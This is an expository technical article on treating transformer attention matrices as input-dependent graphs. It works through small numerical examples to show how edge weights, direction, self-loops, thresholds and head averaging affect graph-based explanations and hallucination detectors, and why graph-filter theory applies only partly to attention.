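# Reading a softmax attention matrix as an input-dependent graph: what it explains and what it does not

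## Attention, graphs and what counts as an explanation

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a sensor, by mixing information between its positions. Components called attention heads do this mixing. For every input, a head computes a square matrix of weights, the attention matrix, and each weight sets how much one position takes from another. A square matrix of weights is also the usual way to write down a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges between them. One can therefore read an attention matrix as a graph that has the input's positions as its nodes and changes with the input.

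Some researchers use this reading only to describe the computation, which lets them apply graph theory to a neural network. Others treat a heavy edge as an explanation, claiming that the model answered as it did because one word attended to another. The description is sound almost by definition, but the explanation needs its own evidence.

### From a sequence to a matrix of weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, 512 numbers long in the original version. Attention itself does not depend on the order of the tokens, so the model adds to each vector a second one, called a positional encoding, that marks the token's position in the sequence. In a time series, the positions are time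 steps and the vectors come from the measurements, but everything after that works the same way.

The vectors form the rows of a matrix X, one per position. A head multiplies X by three learned matrices to give each position a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys set the weights used to mix the values. To score position j for position i, the head divides the dot product of i's query and j's key by √d, where d is the number of entries in each. The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax that follows into a region where the model hardly learns.

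That next step is the softmax. It takes the exponential of every score in a row and divides by the row's total, which leaves positive numbers that sum to 1. In one line:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), and the head's output is AV,

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and the softmax works on each row separately. A is the attention matrix. "Position i attends to position j with weight A_ij" is jargon for one entry of it and means nothing more than that.

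Models that generate text add a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The head sets every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the corresponding weights are 0 and A is lower triangular. As an invented example with three tokens, suppose the scaled scores are 1 and 0 for "chase" and 0, 2 and 1 for "cats".

| Attending position | dogs | chase | cats |
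|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chase | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| cats | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

If the values were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 40, the head would output 10 at "dogs", about 12.7 at "chase" and about 24 at "cats". The rows, unlike the columns, sum to 1. "Dogs" can attend only to itself, so its weight of 1 carries no information about the sentence.

Raising one token's score also lowers the weights of the other tokens in the row, even if their keys have not changed, so an entry of A measures a share of the row's total weight and not an absolute strength. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) tried sigmoid weights, which do not have to sum to 1, because in some tasks there is no reason for a higher weight on one item to lower the weights of the others.

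### What surrounds the head

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own query, key and value projections and hence its own matrix A. The original model had eight heads per layer, each with d = 64. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. For a given input, a model therefore has a separate attention graph for every head in every layer.

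The layer then adds the result to the position's existing vector. This addition, the residual path, lets information stay at a position without crossing any edge. A small feed-forward network, the position-wise MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms each position's vector separately, and the layer adds the output to the vector from before this step. Layers also rescale the vectors to control their size. Vaswani and colleagues did this after each step, while newer models usually do it before.

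Only the heads move information between positions, so a graph of A includes every route from one position to another within a layer. But it doesn't show what the MLP computes, and from the sizes that Vaswani and colleagues give, the MLP in one of their encoder layers has about twice as many learned weights as all eight heads together.

### Graphs, signals and messages

Each edge in a directed graph has a start and an end, and each edge in a weighted graph has a numerical weight for its strength. The adjacency matrix contains these weights, with one row and one column per node. Sandryhaila and Moura (2012), in *Discrete Signal Processing on Graphs*, put the weight of the edge from node m to node n in row n, column m. Under that convention, A_ij is the weight of the edge from j to i, the direction in which information flows, and row i of the attention matrix lists the weights of the edges that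 arrive at position i. In the example, the heaviest edge between two different tokens runs from "dogs" to "chase".

A graph signal attaches a number to each node (or a vector, in a transformer). One of Sandryhaila and Moura's examples is the temperature at 150 weather stations across the United States, with each station linked to its closest neighbours. Their basic operation, the graph shift, replaces the number at each node with a weighted sum of the numbers at the nodes that feed into it:

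new s_n = Σ_m A_nm s_m.

This has the same form as AV. The step from 10, 20, 40 to 10, 12.7, 24 was a graph shift with the attention matrix in place of the adjacency matrix. A matrix used this way is called a graph-shift operator. *Graph Filters for Signal Processing and Machine Learning on Graphs* (Isufi, Gama and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the matrix's off-diagonal entries be zero wherever the given graph has no edge.

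Time can be represented as a path, one of the simplest graphs, with one edge from each time step to the next. The path's adjacency matrix has ones just below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying the series 10, 20, 40 by this matrix gives 0, 10, 20, the same series one step late. Ortega, Frossard and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Signal Processing*, start from the fact that this matrix is both the delay of ordinary signal processing and the adjacency matrix of a graph of time. They link the last step to the first, which closes the path into a cycle and would give 40, 10, 20. *Understanding Concepts in Graph Signal Processing for Neurophysiological Signal Analysis* (2023) reserves that extra link for periodic signals. Engineers build filters as polynomials in the delay, also called the shift.

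A delay sends each sample to exactly one place. *An Example-Driven Introduction to Data Analytics on Graphs* (2019) describes a shift on a general graph as "one-to-many". Attention is also one-to-many, because "dogs" contributes to all three positions.

Machine learning has its own terms for the same operation. A graph neural network updates the vectors on the nodes of a graph by message passing, which *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) breaks into three steps. Each neighbour j of a node i produces a message, node i sums or averages the messages, and it then computes its new vector from the old one and the result. In attention, the message from j to i is j's value vector times A_ij, the aggregation is a sum, and the update consists of the residual path and the MLP.

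### Where the graph reading came from

The idea had no single inventor. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* already described transformer attention as an all-to-all message passing operation. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) was a more influential source. It started with data that already had a graph, such as 2,708 scientific documents with 5,429 citation links between them, and used a softmax to weight the documents linked to each one. The data supplied the edges, so the model computed only their weights. The paper also notes that without the restriction to neighbours, every node may attend to every other and the model drops "all structural information". *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) adds a practical reason for the restriction, since an unrestricted matrix for a network of 50,000 nodes would have billions of entries.

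Without the restriction to neighbouring nodes, a graph attention network is close to a transformer. Chaitanya Joshi made that argument for a wide audience in a 2020 essay in The Gradient, *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, which treats a sentence as a graph with an edge between every pair of words and credits earlier talks and papers with the link. His 2025 paper of the same title sets out the equations side by side. They look more alike than the original architectures were, because Joshi writes the graph attention network with dot-product scores, whereas Veličković and colleagues scored each pair of nodes with a small neural network. Both architectures compute softmax weights and use them to take a weighted sum.

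Joshi's graph is complete, so all the information specific to an input is in the edge weights. *Graph Variate Neural Networks* (Roy, Moshfeghi and Smith, 2025) explicitly describes self-attention as convolution on a "data-driven, directed graph" whose adjacency matrix is A. However, this description appears in an appendix, and the model the paper proposes links channels, such as EEG electrodes or road sensors, rather than time steps. The paper also treats a row of A as the edges that leave a token, the reverse of Sandryhaila and Moura's convention. The numbers are the same either way, but anyone who compares counts of incoming and outgoing edges across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

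Vaswani and colleagues thought self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and reported heads whose behaviour seemed related to syntax. Veličković and colleagues expected a similar benefit. In 2020, Joshi asked whether one could tell from the way the network aggregates which edges are most important and what they might mean, and wrote that he was not convinced.

### Three questions about one edge

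Much of the disagreement over attention comes from treating separate questions as one. Suppose a model forecasts hourly electricity demand, and one of its attention heads puts a weight of 0.6 on the edge from 6 pm yesterday to 6 pm today.

At 6 pm today, the head outputs 0.6 times yesterday's value vector plus a mixture of the other hours' value vectors with a total weight of 0.4. The matrix is enough to establish this, without an experiment.

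The attention matrix does not show what the model's output depended on. Yesterday's value vector may be close to zero, so even a weight of 0.6 would add little to the head's output. A second head may supply the same information, or later layers may cancel it. To find out, we have to change the edge, or something else in the running model, and measure how the forecast changes.

An edge in the attention graph need not show what causes what in the data. Demand is similar yesterday evening and this evening because people come home and cook at about the same hour, not because yesterday's demand produces today's. The forecast may depend heavily on the edge between the two evenings, and that dependence may make it a good forecast, but a power cut yesterday evening would have had little effect on demand today.

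Isufi and colleagues distinguish physical networks, whose edges physically exist, such as pipes or power lines, from abstract networks, whose edges represent dependencies between data points, such as a correlation between two brain regions. An attention graph has features of both, which is probably why it misleads people. Its edges are real channels that carry vectors inside the model, but they are at best evidence of a dependency in the world that produced the data.

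### Faithful and plausible explanations

The standard terms for explaining a model's output come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but is unrelated to how the model reached the prediction. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) similarly defines plausibility as the power to convince, whether or not the model was correct.

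Even a useful explanation may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation. They would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. Their argument is hard to rebut, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

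The rule applies especially to attention graphs. When a heavy edge joins a pronoun to the right noun, or one evening to the evening before in electricity data, the graph matches what the viewer already knows. That match makes the graph plausible but does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against calling any method "inherently interpretable" without a test. They use attention as their example because by 2019 researchers openly disagreed about whether its weights explain predictions. Reading the weights as a map of importance also requires the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse.

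An explanation can also be faithful to a model without being true of the world. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness from giving the correct grounds for an answer. If a model has learned to predict from an accidental pattern in its training data, a faithful explanation describes that pattern. Expert knowledge of electricity markets, though good evidence about what drives demand, is therefore poor evidence about what drove a model's forecast.

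Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will not match the model's behavior on some inputs, and a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and measuring it for a particular model and task, or even for a particular region of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. On that view, "attention is explanation" and "attention is not explanation" are both too general to test, and anyone making a claim about an edge has to specify the model, task and inputs it covers.

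## Building a graph from one attention head

Turning an attention matrix into a graph requires choosing the edge weights, the direction of the edges, and how to treat weak edges, a position's attention to itself and the other heads in the layer. Authors often cover these choices in a line or two of a methods section, although some choices discard most of the matrix.

A time series of three steps is enough to show the effects. Let x = (1, 0, 2), and suppose the head uses each number directly as the query, key and value of its time step. Then d is 1, and the score of step j for step i is x_i times x_j. Step 3 gives steps 1, 2 and 3 scores of 2, 0 and 4. With a causal mask, the head computes:

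| Attending step | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 1.851 |

The graph has three nodes and six edges. Three of the edges are self-loops, which start and end at the same node.

### Scores before the softmax or weights after it

The edge weights could come from the scores or from the softmax output. Raw scores can be negative, which many graph measures do not allow, but their exponentials are always positive. Let E be the matrix with E_ij = exp(score of j for i) wherever the mask allows the pair, and 0 elsewhere. Let D be the diagonal matrix of E's row sums, so that D_ii = Σ_j E_ij. The softmax divides each row of E by its sum, which means that

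A = D⁻¹E.

D_ii is the weighted degree of node i, the total weight of the edges that arrive there, and A is a degree-normalised adjacency matrix. Ali, Galanti and Wolf (2023), in *Centered Self-Attention Layers*, and Choi, Wi and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!*, both write attention this way, and Ali and colleagues credit the observation to earlier work. Choi and colleagues mistakenly call the result "symmetrically normalized". Symmetric normalisation would be D^(-1/2) E D^(-1/2), whereas D⁻¹E divides only by the degree of the receiving node. Without the mask, E in the example would be symmetric, because the queries equal the keys, but A would not be. Step 1 would give step 3 a weight of 0.665, and step 3 would give step 1 a weight of 0.117.

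Now change x_1 from 1 to 3 and leave the other two steps alone. The third rows of E and A become:

| | step 1 | step 2 | step 3 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E before | 7.39 | 1 | 54.6 | 62.99 |
| E after | 403.4 | 1 | 54.6 | 459.0 |
| A before | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 1 |
| A after | 0.879 | 0.002 | 0.119 | 1 |

The output at step 3 rises from 1.851 to about 2.875. Step 3's weight on itself falls from 0.867 to 0.119 entirely because the row sum is larger. Step 3 and its score for itself did not change.

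A normalised edge therefore depends on other positions as well as the two it joins. If the weight between the same two words is high in one sentence and low in another, their scores before the softmax may be equal in both, with a stronger match elsewhere in the second sentence.

Ratios within a row are safer to compare, because the weights share a denominator and so the ratio of any two depends only on their scores. For example, the ratio of A_33 to A_32 is exp(4 − 0), or 54.6, both before and after the change.

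A graph built from E would have weights that do belong to pairs, but the scale of each row of E is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score in row 3 multiplies that row of E by about 148 and changes neither A nor the head's output. A trained model can easily contain such shifts, since adding one fixed vector to every key moves all the scores in a row by the same amount. The model never uses the difference between an entry of E in row 2 and one in row 3, so the two are not comparable. After the first layer, the vectors that produce the scores also contain information from other positions, so even E_ij no longer depends only on the original tokens at i and j.

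The post-softmax matrix A is the better default because it contains the coefficients that the head applies to the values. However, it omits the row sums in D, so A alone cannot distinguish a position with several strong matches from one with several equally poor ones.

### Which way the edges point

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, draw an edge from j to i when i attends to j, as Sandryhaila and Moura do. Buehler (2025), in *Graph-Aware Isomorphic Attention for Adaptive Dynamics in Transformers*, draws it from i to j, as Roy and colleagues do. This second convention has a sensible origin in random walks, since a matrix whose rows sum to 1 can describe a walker that steps from i to j with probability A_ij. The walker moves from the attending position to the attended one, opposite to the flow of information.

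Some papers use both edge directions. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) write an edge as (i, j) when token i attends to token j, but their graph neural network passes messages from j to i.

Reversing every arrow swaps incoming and outgoing in every directed measure. When the arrows point the way information flows, each position has a total incoming weight of 1, and its outgoing weight is its column sum. In the example, the column sums are 1.617, 0.516 and 0.867, so step 1 is the biggest source. When the arrows are reversed, each position has a total outgoing weight of 1, and step 1 is the biggest destination.

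The direction of the arrows also matters for measures that ignore the weights. Wu and colleagues define a centre node as one from which directed paths lead to every other node. Under a causal mask, this is the first token, because every later token can attend to it. Reversing the arrows makes the last token the centre node, so anyone who applied their results to the reversed graph would reach the opposite conclusion about which end of a text dominates.

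### Self-loops

The diagonal of A holds each position's weight on itself, which appears in the graph as a self-loop. In the example, self-loops account for 79% of all the weight, and step 1 has no other incoming edge. Self-loops are easy to confuse with the residual path. A self-loop carries the position's value vector scaled by A_ii, whereas the residual path adds the position's old vector without scaling it.

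Deleting the self-loops makes a picture easier to read, which is why Wu and colleagues leave them out of a diagram, but it can mislead in a calculation. Without its self-loop, row 3 of the example sums to 0.133. Rescaling the row to sum to 1 raises step 1's weight from 0.117, its actual share of the mixture, to 0.881, so step 1 appears to supply nearly everything that step 3 receives from the head.

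Frasca and colleagues avoid the problem by storing a token's attention to itself as a node feature and keeping edges only between different tokens. They also show that an earlier method, LLM-Check, can depend entirely on the diagonal. LLM-Check uses the logarithm of the attention matrix's determinant to look for hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements in a model's output. A causal mask makes the matrix lower triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries, which are the self-loops. In the example, the determinant falls from 0.43 to 0.06 when x_1 changes to 3.

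Some pipelines discard self-loops unintentionally. Most spectral measures use the graph Laplacian, which is a diagonal matrix of the adjacency matrix's row sums minus the adjacency matrix itself. Each self-loop's weight appears in both matrices, so it cancels.

### Which edges to keep

The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so softmax gives some weight to every position the mask allows. Wu and colleagues write that softmax "cannot fundamentally disconnect any directed edge". The mask alone therefore fixes the edge set. With a full causal mask, N positions have N(N+1)/2 edges including self-loops, which is 500,500 for a text of 1,000 tokens. Every head with that mask has the same edges for every text of that length, and only the weights vary. A narrower mask removes the same edges regardless of the text's content. The language model Mistral-7B, for example, lets each token attend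 only within a window of 4,096 tokens.

Some computed softmax weights are exactly zero because very small values underflow, or round to zero. In *Softpick*, Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) trained two language models with ordinary softmax and found that zeros made up 4.53% of the unmasked entries in the 340-million-parameter model and 4.28% in the 1.8-billion-parameter one. These missing edges result from the precision of the arithmetic, so it would be unwise to treat them as meaningful.

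Zuhri and colleagues also trained models with a replacement for softmax that can remove edges. Their function, softpick, subtracts 1 from the exponential of each score and sets negative results to zero. It then divides by the sum of the absolute values of the results, taken before the negative ones were set to zero. In row 3 of the example, step 2's score of 0 now gives a weight of exactly 0, and the row becomes about 0.107, 0 and 0.893. Row 2, where both scores are 0, becomes all zeros, so step 2 receives nothing from the head. In the trained softpick models, more than 95% of the allowed entries were exactly zero. The larger softpick model scored lower than its softmax counterpart on all the language benchmarks, including 68.6% against 72.7% on a set of easy science questions.

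For a softmax model, anyone who wants a sparse graph has to impose a threshold. Frasca and colleagues keep an edge if its weight exceeds a threshold in at least one head of one layer. They then train a graph neural network to flag hallucinated tokens in a language model's answers to questions about documents. They tried five thresholds and measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where higher is better:

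| Threshold | Average edges per graph | AUPR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 197,785 | 40.1 |
| 0.01 | 58,999 | 40.3 |
| 0.05 | 14,884 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 7,459 | 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 1,119 | 38.4 |

This detector can do without nearly all the weak edges, but it does need some edges. On a different task, news summaries, removing the graph structure altogether lowered the score from 22.7% to 19.2%. The number of edges varies by a factor of 177 across the table, and the graph's density varies with it, so a density or a count of components is meaningless without the threshold.

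*CodeTD* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in computer code, objects to thresholds because nobody knows the best value in advance and because the shape of the graph changes in jumps. The running example shows such a jump. With a threshold of 0.12, the only edge into step 3 is its self-loop. Changing x_1 to 3 replaces that self-loop with an edge from step 1, even though the softmax weights change continuously with x_1.

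A fixed threshold also treats early and late positions differently. Under a causal mask, position i divides a total weight of 1 among i positions, so the average weight in its row is 1/i. At the 1,000th token, a head that attends evenly to all available positions gives each one a weight of 0.001. A threshold of 0.05 removes all of these weights, although together they produce the head's entire output at that token. Each weak edge may contribute little, as Frasca and colleagues argue in defence of thresholding, but their sum can be large. Reporting how much of each row's weight remains after thresholding would show how much was lost.

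Another option is to keep a fixed share of the edges. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) keeps only the weights in a top percentile. This avoids guessing a cutoff for each model, but texts of equal length end up with roughly the same number of edges, so the edge count no longer shows whether attention was concentrated or diffuse.

A node can also represent several tokens. *LEMON* (2026), a method for monitoring language models for misbehaviour, discards all edges between prompt tokens and merges the prompt into a single node. It also groups consecutive response tokens into windows and makes each window a node. The resulting graph is much smaller and, according to the paper, keeps the information relevant to detecting hallucinations. It can show that a passage of the response drew on the prompt, but not which word of the prompt.

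### One graph per head or one per layer

A layer with H heads has H graphs. Many authors want only one, and the simplest way to get it is to average the heads' attention matrices, as Samaga and colleagues do before they select the strongest edges.

Averaging the attention matrices of several heads gives a matrix whose rows still sum to 1, but the model generally doesn't multiply anything by it. Averaging would give the right result only if all the heads shared the same values and the layer treated their outputs alike. Suppose that at step 3, one head attends only to step 1 and another only to step 2. Their average puts a weight of 0.5 on each step, the same as for two heads that each divide their attention equally between those steps, although the two pairs of heads may compute quite different things.

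Averaging can also hide a specialised head. If one head out of 32 gives an edge a weight of 0.9 and the others give it almost nothing, the mean is about 0.03, and a threshold of 0.05 removes the edge. Applying the threshold to each head first, as Frasca and colleagues do, keeps the edge. They then attach to each edge its weights in every head and layer. This loses much less information than averaging, but the result is too large to inspect by eye.

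Several recent papers combine attention heads using a weighted average. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) allows any non-negative head weights that sum to 1. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) and *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) weight each head by its "attention mass", the sum of all the entries in its matrix. This is the same as a plain average, because each of the N rows sums to 1, so each of the H heads has a mass of exactly N and a weight of N/(HN) = 1/H.

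Both papers state that the mass is N, and Noël keeps the formula for generality and for compatibility with sparse forms of attention. Even so, Noël reports different results for the two methods in a test that uses the attention graphs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to tell valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. Accuracy was 94.1% with mass weighting and 93.6% with uniform weighting. The formula cannot produce any gap for a model with ordinary softmax attention, so rounding or some other difference between the two runs is a more likely cause.

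The identity fails for some newer models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists two language models, GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash, that add a learned term for each head to the softmax denominator. In GPT-OSS, the term acts as the score of an extra, empty position. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards this position's weight without rescaling the rest, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than 1.

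If b is the learned score, the matrix becomes A = (D + e^b I)⁻¹E, where I is the identity matrix. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this equals ordinary softmax with each row multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, which for row i is D_ii/(D_ii + e^b) in the notation used here. With b = 0, the rows of the example sum to 0.731, 0.667 and 0.984, for a total mass of 2.38 instead of 3. The ratios within a row stay the same, but the row sums of E now affect the output. Heads in these models can also differ in mass, so weighting by mass would give more weight to heads with more mass.

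### Making the graph symmetric

Most spectral methods need an undirected graph. Noël and *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* obtain one by averaging the matrix with its transpose:

W = (A + Aᵀ)/2.

Replacing the attention matrix A with the undirected graph W = (A + Aᵀ)/2 loses information about direction if the model has no causal mask. Two positions can then attend to each other, and weights of 0.9 one way and 0.1 the other produce the same undirected edge as 0.5 both ways. With a causal mask, only one of the two directions ever has any weight, so doubling W's entries below the diagonal and setting those above it to zero recovers A. This requires knowing the order of the positions, and measures that ignore the order treat every connection as two-way.

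Apart from self-loops, a causal attention graph has no directed cycles, because information never moves to an earlier position. If we ignore direction, however, the edges from step 1 to step 2, from step 1 to step 3 and from step 2 to step 3 form a triangle. Samaga and colleagues track undirected loops like this one from layer to layer and suggest that some of them may be "flawed, circular reasoning pathways", although information cannot travel around such a loop within one layer's causal graph. The loops may still help to detect hallucinations. On human-annotated passages, the best version of the method scored 82% to 83% for three models, compared with 68% to 72% for LLM-Check and 50% for chance. This result supports using loops as a statistical signal, but it does not show that the model reasons in circles.

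Symmetrising also undoes the normalisation. Every row of A sums to 1, but the rows of W in the example sum to 1.309, 0.758 and 0.933. Each sum is halfway between 1 and the position's column sum in A, so a position that receives a lot of attention gets a high degree. W also no longer describes the head's computation. Multiplying W by the values gives 1.117 at step 1, where the head outputs 1. The extra 0.117 comes from step 3, which the mask prevents step 1 from attending to.

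## How an attention graph differs from a fixed graph-shift operator

A head's output AV has the same form as a graph shift, but nearly all the theorems of graph signal processing assume a shift operator S that stays the same whatever signal it acts on. A head computes A from the same vectors that it then mixes, so several of the guarantees that come with a fixed S no longer hold, although some still do.

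### What a fixed operator provides

A graph filter adds up several shifts of one signal. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, define it as a polynomial in the shift operator:

H(S)x = Σ_k h_k S^k x = h_0 x + h_1 Sx + h_2 S²x + …

The numbers h_k are the filter's taps. Each multiplication by S brings in values from one edge further away. On a path of time steps, where S is the delay, the taps h_0 = h_1 = 0.5 average each step's value with the one before it. For x = (1, 0, 2), the result is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

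The filter is linear, so doubling the signal doubles the output, and filtering the sum of two signals gives the sum of the two filtered signals. It is also shift-invariant, meaning that H(S)Sx = S H(S)x, because powers of S commute. Delaying a time series before filtering it, for example, gives the same result as delaying it afterward.

A fixed S can also supply a notion of frequency. An eigenvector of S is a signal that S only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Gama and colleagues assume that S is symmetric, which guarantees enough perpendicular eigenvectors to build any signal. The graph Fourier transform lists how much of each eigenvector a signal contains. A filter multiplies each of these amounts by h(λ) = Σ_k h_k λ^k and never mixes them. As an example, take three nodes in a row with undirected edges between neighbours, and taps h_0 = 0.5 and h_1 = 0.25:

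| Eigenvalue λ | Eigenvector | Amount in x = (1, 0, 2) | h(λ) | Amount in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.414 | (0.5, 0.707, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.854 | 1.280 |
| 0 | (0.707, 0, −0.707) | −0.707 | 0.5 | −0.354 |
| −1.414 | (0.5, −0.707, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.146 | 0.220 |

Adding the components back together gives (0.5, 0.75, 1), the same as 0.5x + 0.25Sx. The eigenvectors depend only on S, so we can compare any two signals on this graph frequency by frequency. A directed graph may not have a basis of eigenvectors. For example, the delay on an open path has too few eigenvectors to form one, but closing the path into a cycle gives a full set.

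The taps do not belong to any particular graph, so a filter trained on one can run on another. Gao, Prorok and Isufi (2023), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Representational Capacity in Graph Neural Networks*, point out that this works even when the number of nodes changes, because each tap is a single number. Gama and colleagues prove that a small change in the graph has a limited effect. Suppose the new operator differs from S by at most ε, after the best relabelling of the nodes, and h(λ) never exceeds 1 in size or changes faster than at a rate C. For a signal of length 1, the two outputs then differ by at most about

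C(1 + δ√N)ε,

where N is the number of nodes and δ, which is never more than 8, measures how far the eigenvectors of the change are from those of S. For a graph neural network with L layers and F features per layer, the bound grows by a factor of L·F^(L−1), which the paper concedes makes it quite loose.

Gama and colleagues state that this stability concerns changes in S, not in the signal x. With a fixed S, the effect of changing x is easy to bound, because linearity and the limit on h(λ) keep the output from changing by more than x does. In attention, a change in x also changes the graph.

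### What breaks when the signal builds the graph

In the running example, a head that uses x = (1, 0, 2) as its queries, keys and values outputs 1.851 at step 3. Doubling x raises the scores at step 3 from 2, 0 and 4 to 8, 0 and 16, so step 3 puts 99.97% of its weight on itself and the output is about 3.999. A graph filter would double the output to 3.702.

Splitting x into two parts shows that sums fail as well:

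| Input | Weights at step 3 | Output at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.333 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0.018, 0.018, 0.965 | 1.929 |
| Sum of the two outputs | | 2.263 |
| (1, 0, 2) | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 1.851 |

Every graph filter on every fixed graph obeys superposition, so no choice of S and taps can reproduce this head.

Choi and colleagues, and Wi, Choi and Park (2025) in *Learning Advanced Self-Attention for Linear Transformers in the Singular Value Domain*, describe attention as the simplest graph filter, with S = A, h_1 = 1 and all other taps 0. This description is correct for a single input, but it does not extend to running the head twice. Multiplying x by A twice gives 1.730 at step 3, whereas feeding the head's output, (1, 0.5, 1.851), back into the same head gives 1.628, because the head computes new attention weights from that output. Two stacked attention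 layers therefore do not apply the square of one shift operator, even if both layers have identical learned weights. The argument for shift invariance also fails, because it needs the same matrix on both sides.

The frequencies change with the input too. Under a causal mask, the eigenvalues of A are its diagonal entries, which in the example are 1, 0.5 and 0.867. Changing x_1 from 1 to 3 lowers the last one to 0.119. The two inputs have different eigenvectors and different eigenvalues, so their components can't be compared on a common scale. Roy and colleagues accept this in the transform they define for their own input-dependent graphs, which has a separate basis for every time step. They prove that it conserves a signal's energy at each step separately.

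Wi and colleagues note that a directed graph may have no eigendecomposition, and that computing a new one for every batch of inputs would take too much computation. They instead use the singular value decomposition, A = UΣVᵀ, which every matrix has, and replace A^k with UΣ^kVᵀ. This is generally not the k-th power of A. For example, a one-step delay on a path of three nodes has singular values of 1, 1 and 0, which stay the same when squared, so UΣ²Vᵀ is still a one-step delay. Their model learns all three factors directly from the input and never computes A. This may make a good layer, but its k-th term no longer collects information from k edges away.

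### What survives

If we hold A fixed after the head has computed it, the output is linear in the values. With the weights from x = (1, 0, 2), the values (1, 0, 0) give 0.117 at step 3 and the values (0, 0, 2) give 1.734. Their sum, 1.851, is the output for the values (1, 0, 2), and doubling those values doubles the output to 3.702. For one input, the frozen A is an ordinary directed shift operator, so any theorem about such operators applies to it. The head's output is also the exact sum of the contributions from each position.

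Choi and colleagues use the frozen matrix to build a richer filter inside each layer:

H = w_0 I + w_1 A + w_K A^K,

with learned coefficients. To save computation, they approximate A^K by A + (K − 1)(A² − A). Replacing ordinary attention with this filter improved performance by 1.63% in image classification and by 0.31% in causal language modelling. All the powers in the filter come from one A, so within a layer this really is a polynomial on one graph. The next input gets a different graph.

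A frozen matrix divides up an output that the head has already computed, but it may badly mispredict the output for a different input. In general,

A(x′)x′ − A(x)x = A(x)(x′ − x) + (A(x′) − A(x))x′.

The first term on the right is the change the frozen graph predicts, and the second comes from the change in weights. When x_1 rises from 1 to 3, the frozen graph predicts that the output at step 3 will rise by 0.117 × 2, or about 0.235. The output rises by 1.024 instead, and the new weights account for the other 0.789. An edge's weight therefore does not measure how sensitive the output is to the position where the edge starts.

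Two other properties of graph filters hold for an attention head even when its attention matrix varies with the input. The head can run on sequences of any length, because its learned projections do not depend on length. Without a mask or positional encodings, reordering the input positions reorders the outputs in the same way. But the stability bound does not carry over, because its proof assumes fixed taps and a symmetric S that does not depend on x.

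### No general limit on sensitivity

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant K, changing the input changes the output by at most K times as much. A linear filter on a fixed graph always has such a constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that dot-product attention has no such constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

Their proof uses a position whose vector is zero. All its scores are 0, so it attends evenly to every position and outputs the mean. A small change to the vector raises some weights and lowers others, and the output moves more when the other values are more spread out. In the one-number head of the running example, the rate of change is 1/N plus the variance of the values. For x = (c, −c, 0), the output at step 3 changes with x_3 at a rate of 1/3 + 2c²/3, which is 1 when c is 1, 67 when c is 10 and 6,667 when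 c is 100.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the lack of a finite Lipschitz constant could make training unstable when some inputs are close to zero and others are large. Keeping the inputs within a limited range gives attention a finite constant, but its size depends on the range. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reports bounds for attention that grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Newer transformers rescale the vectors just before each head, so a trained head has some finite constant, though it may be too large to guarantee anything useful.

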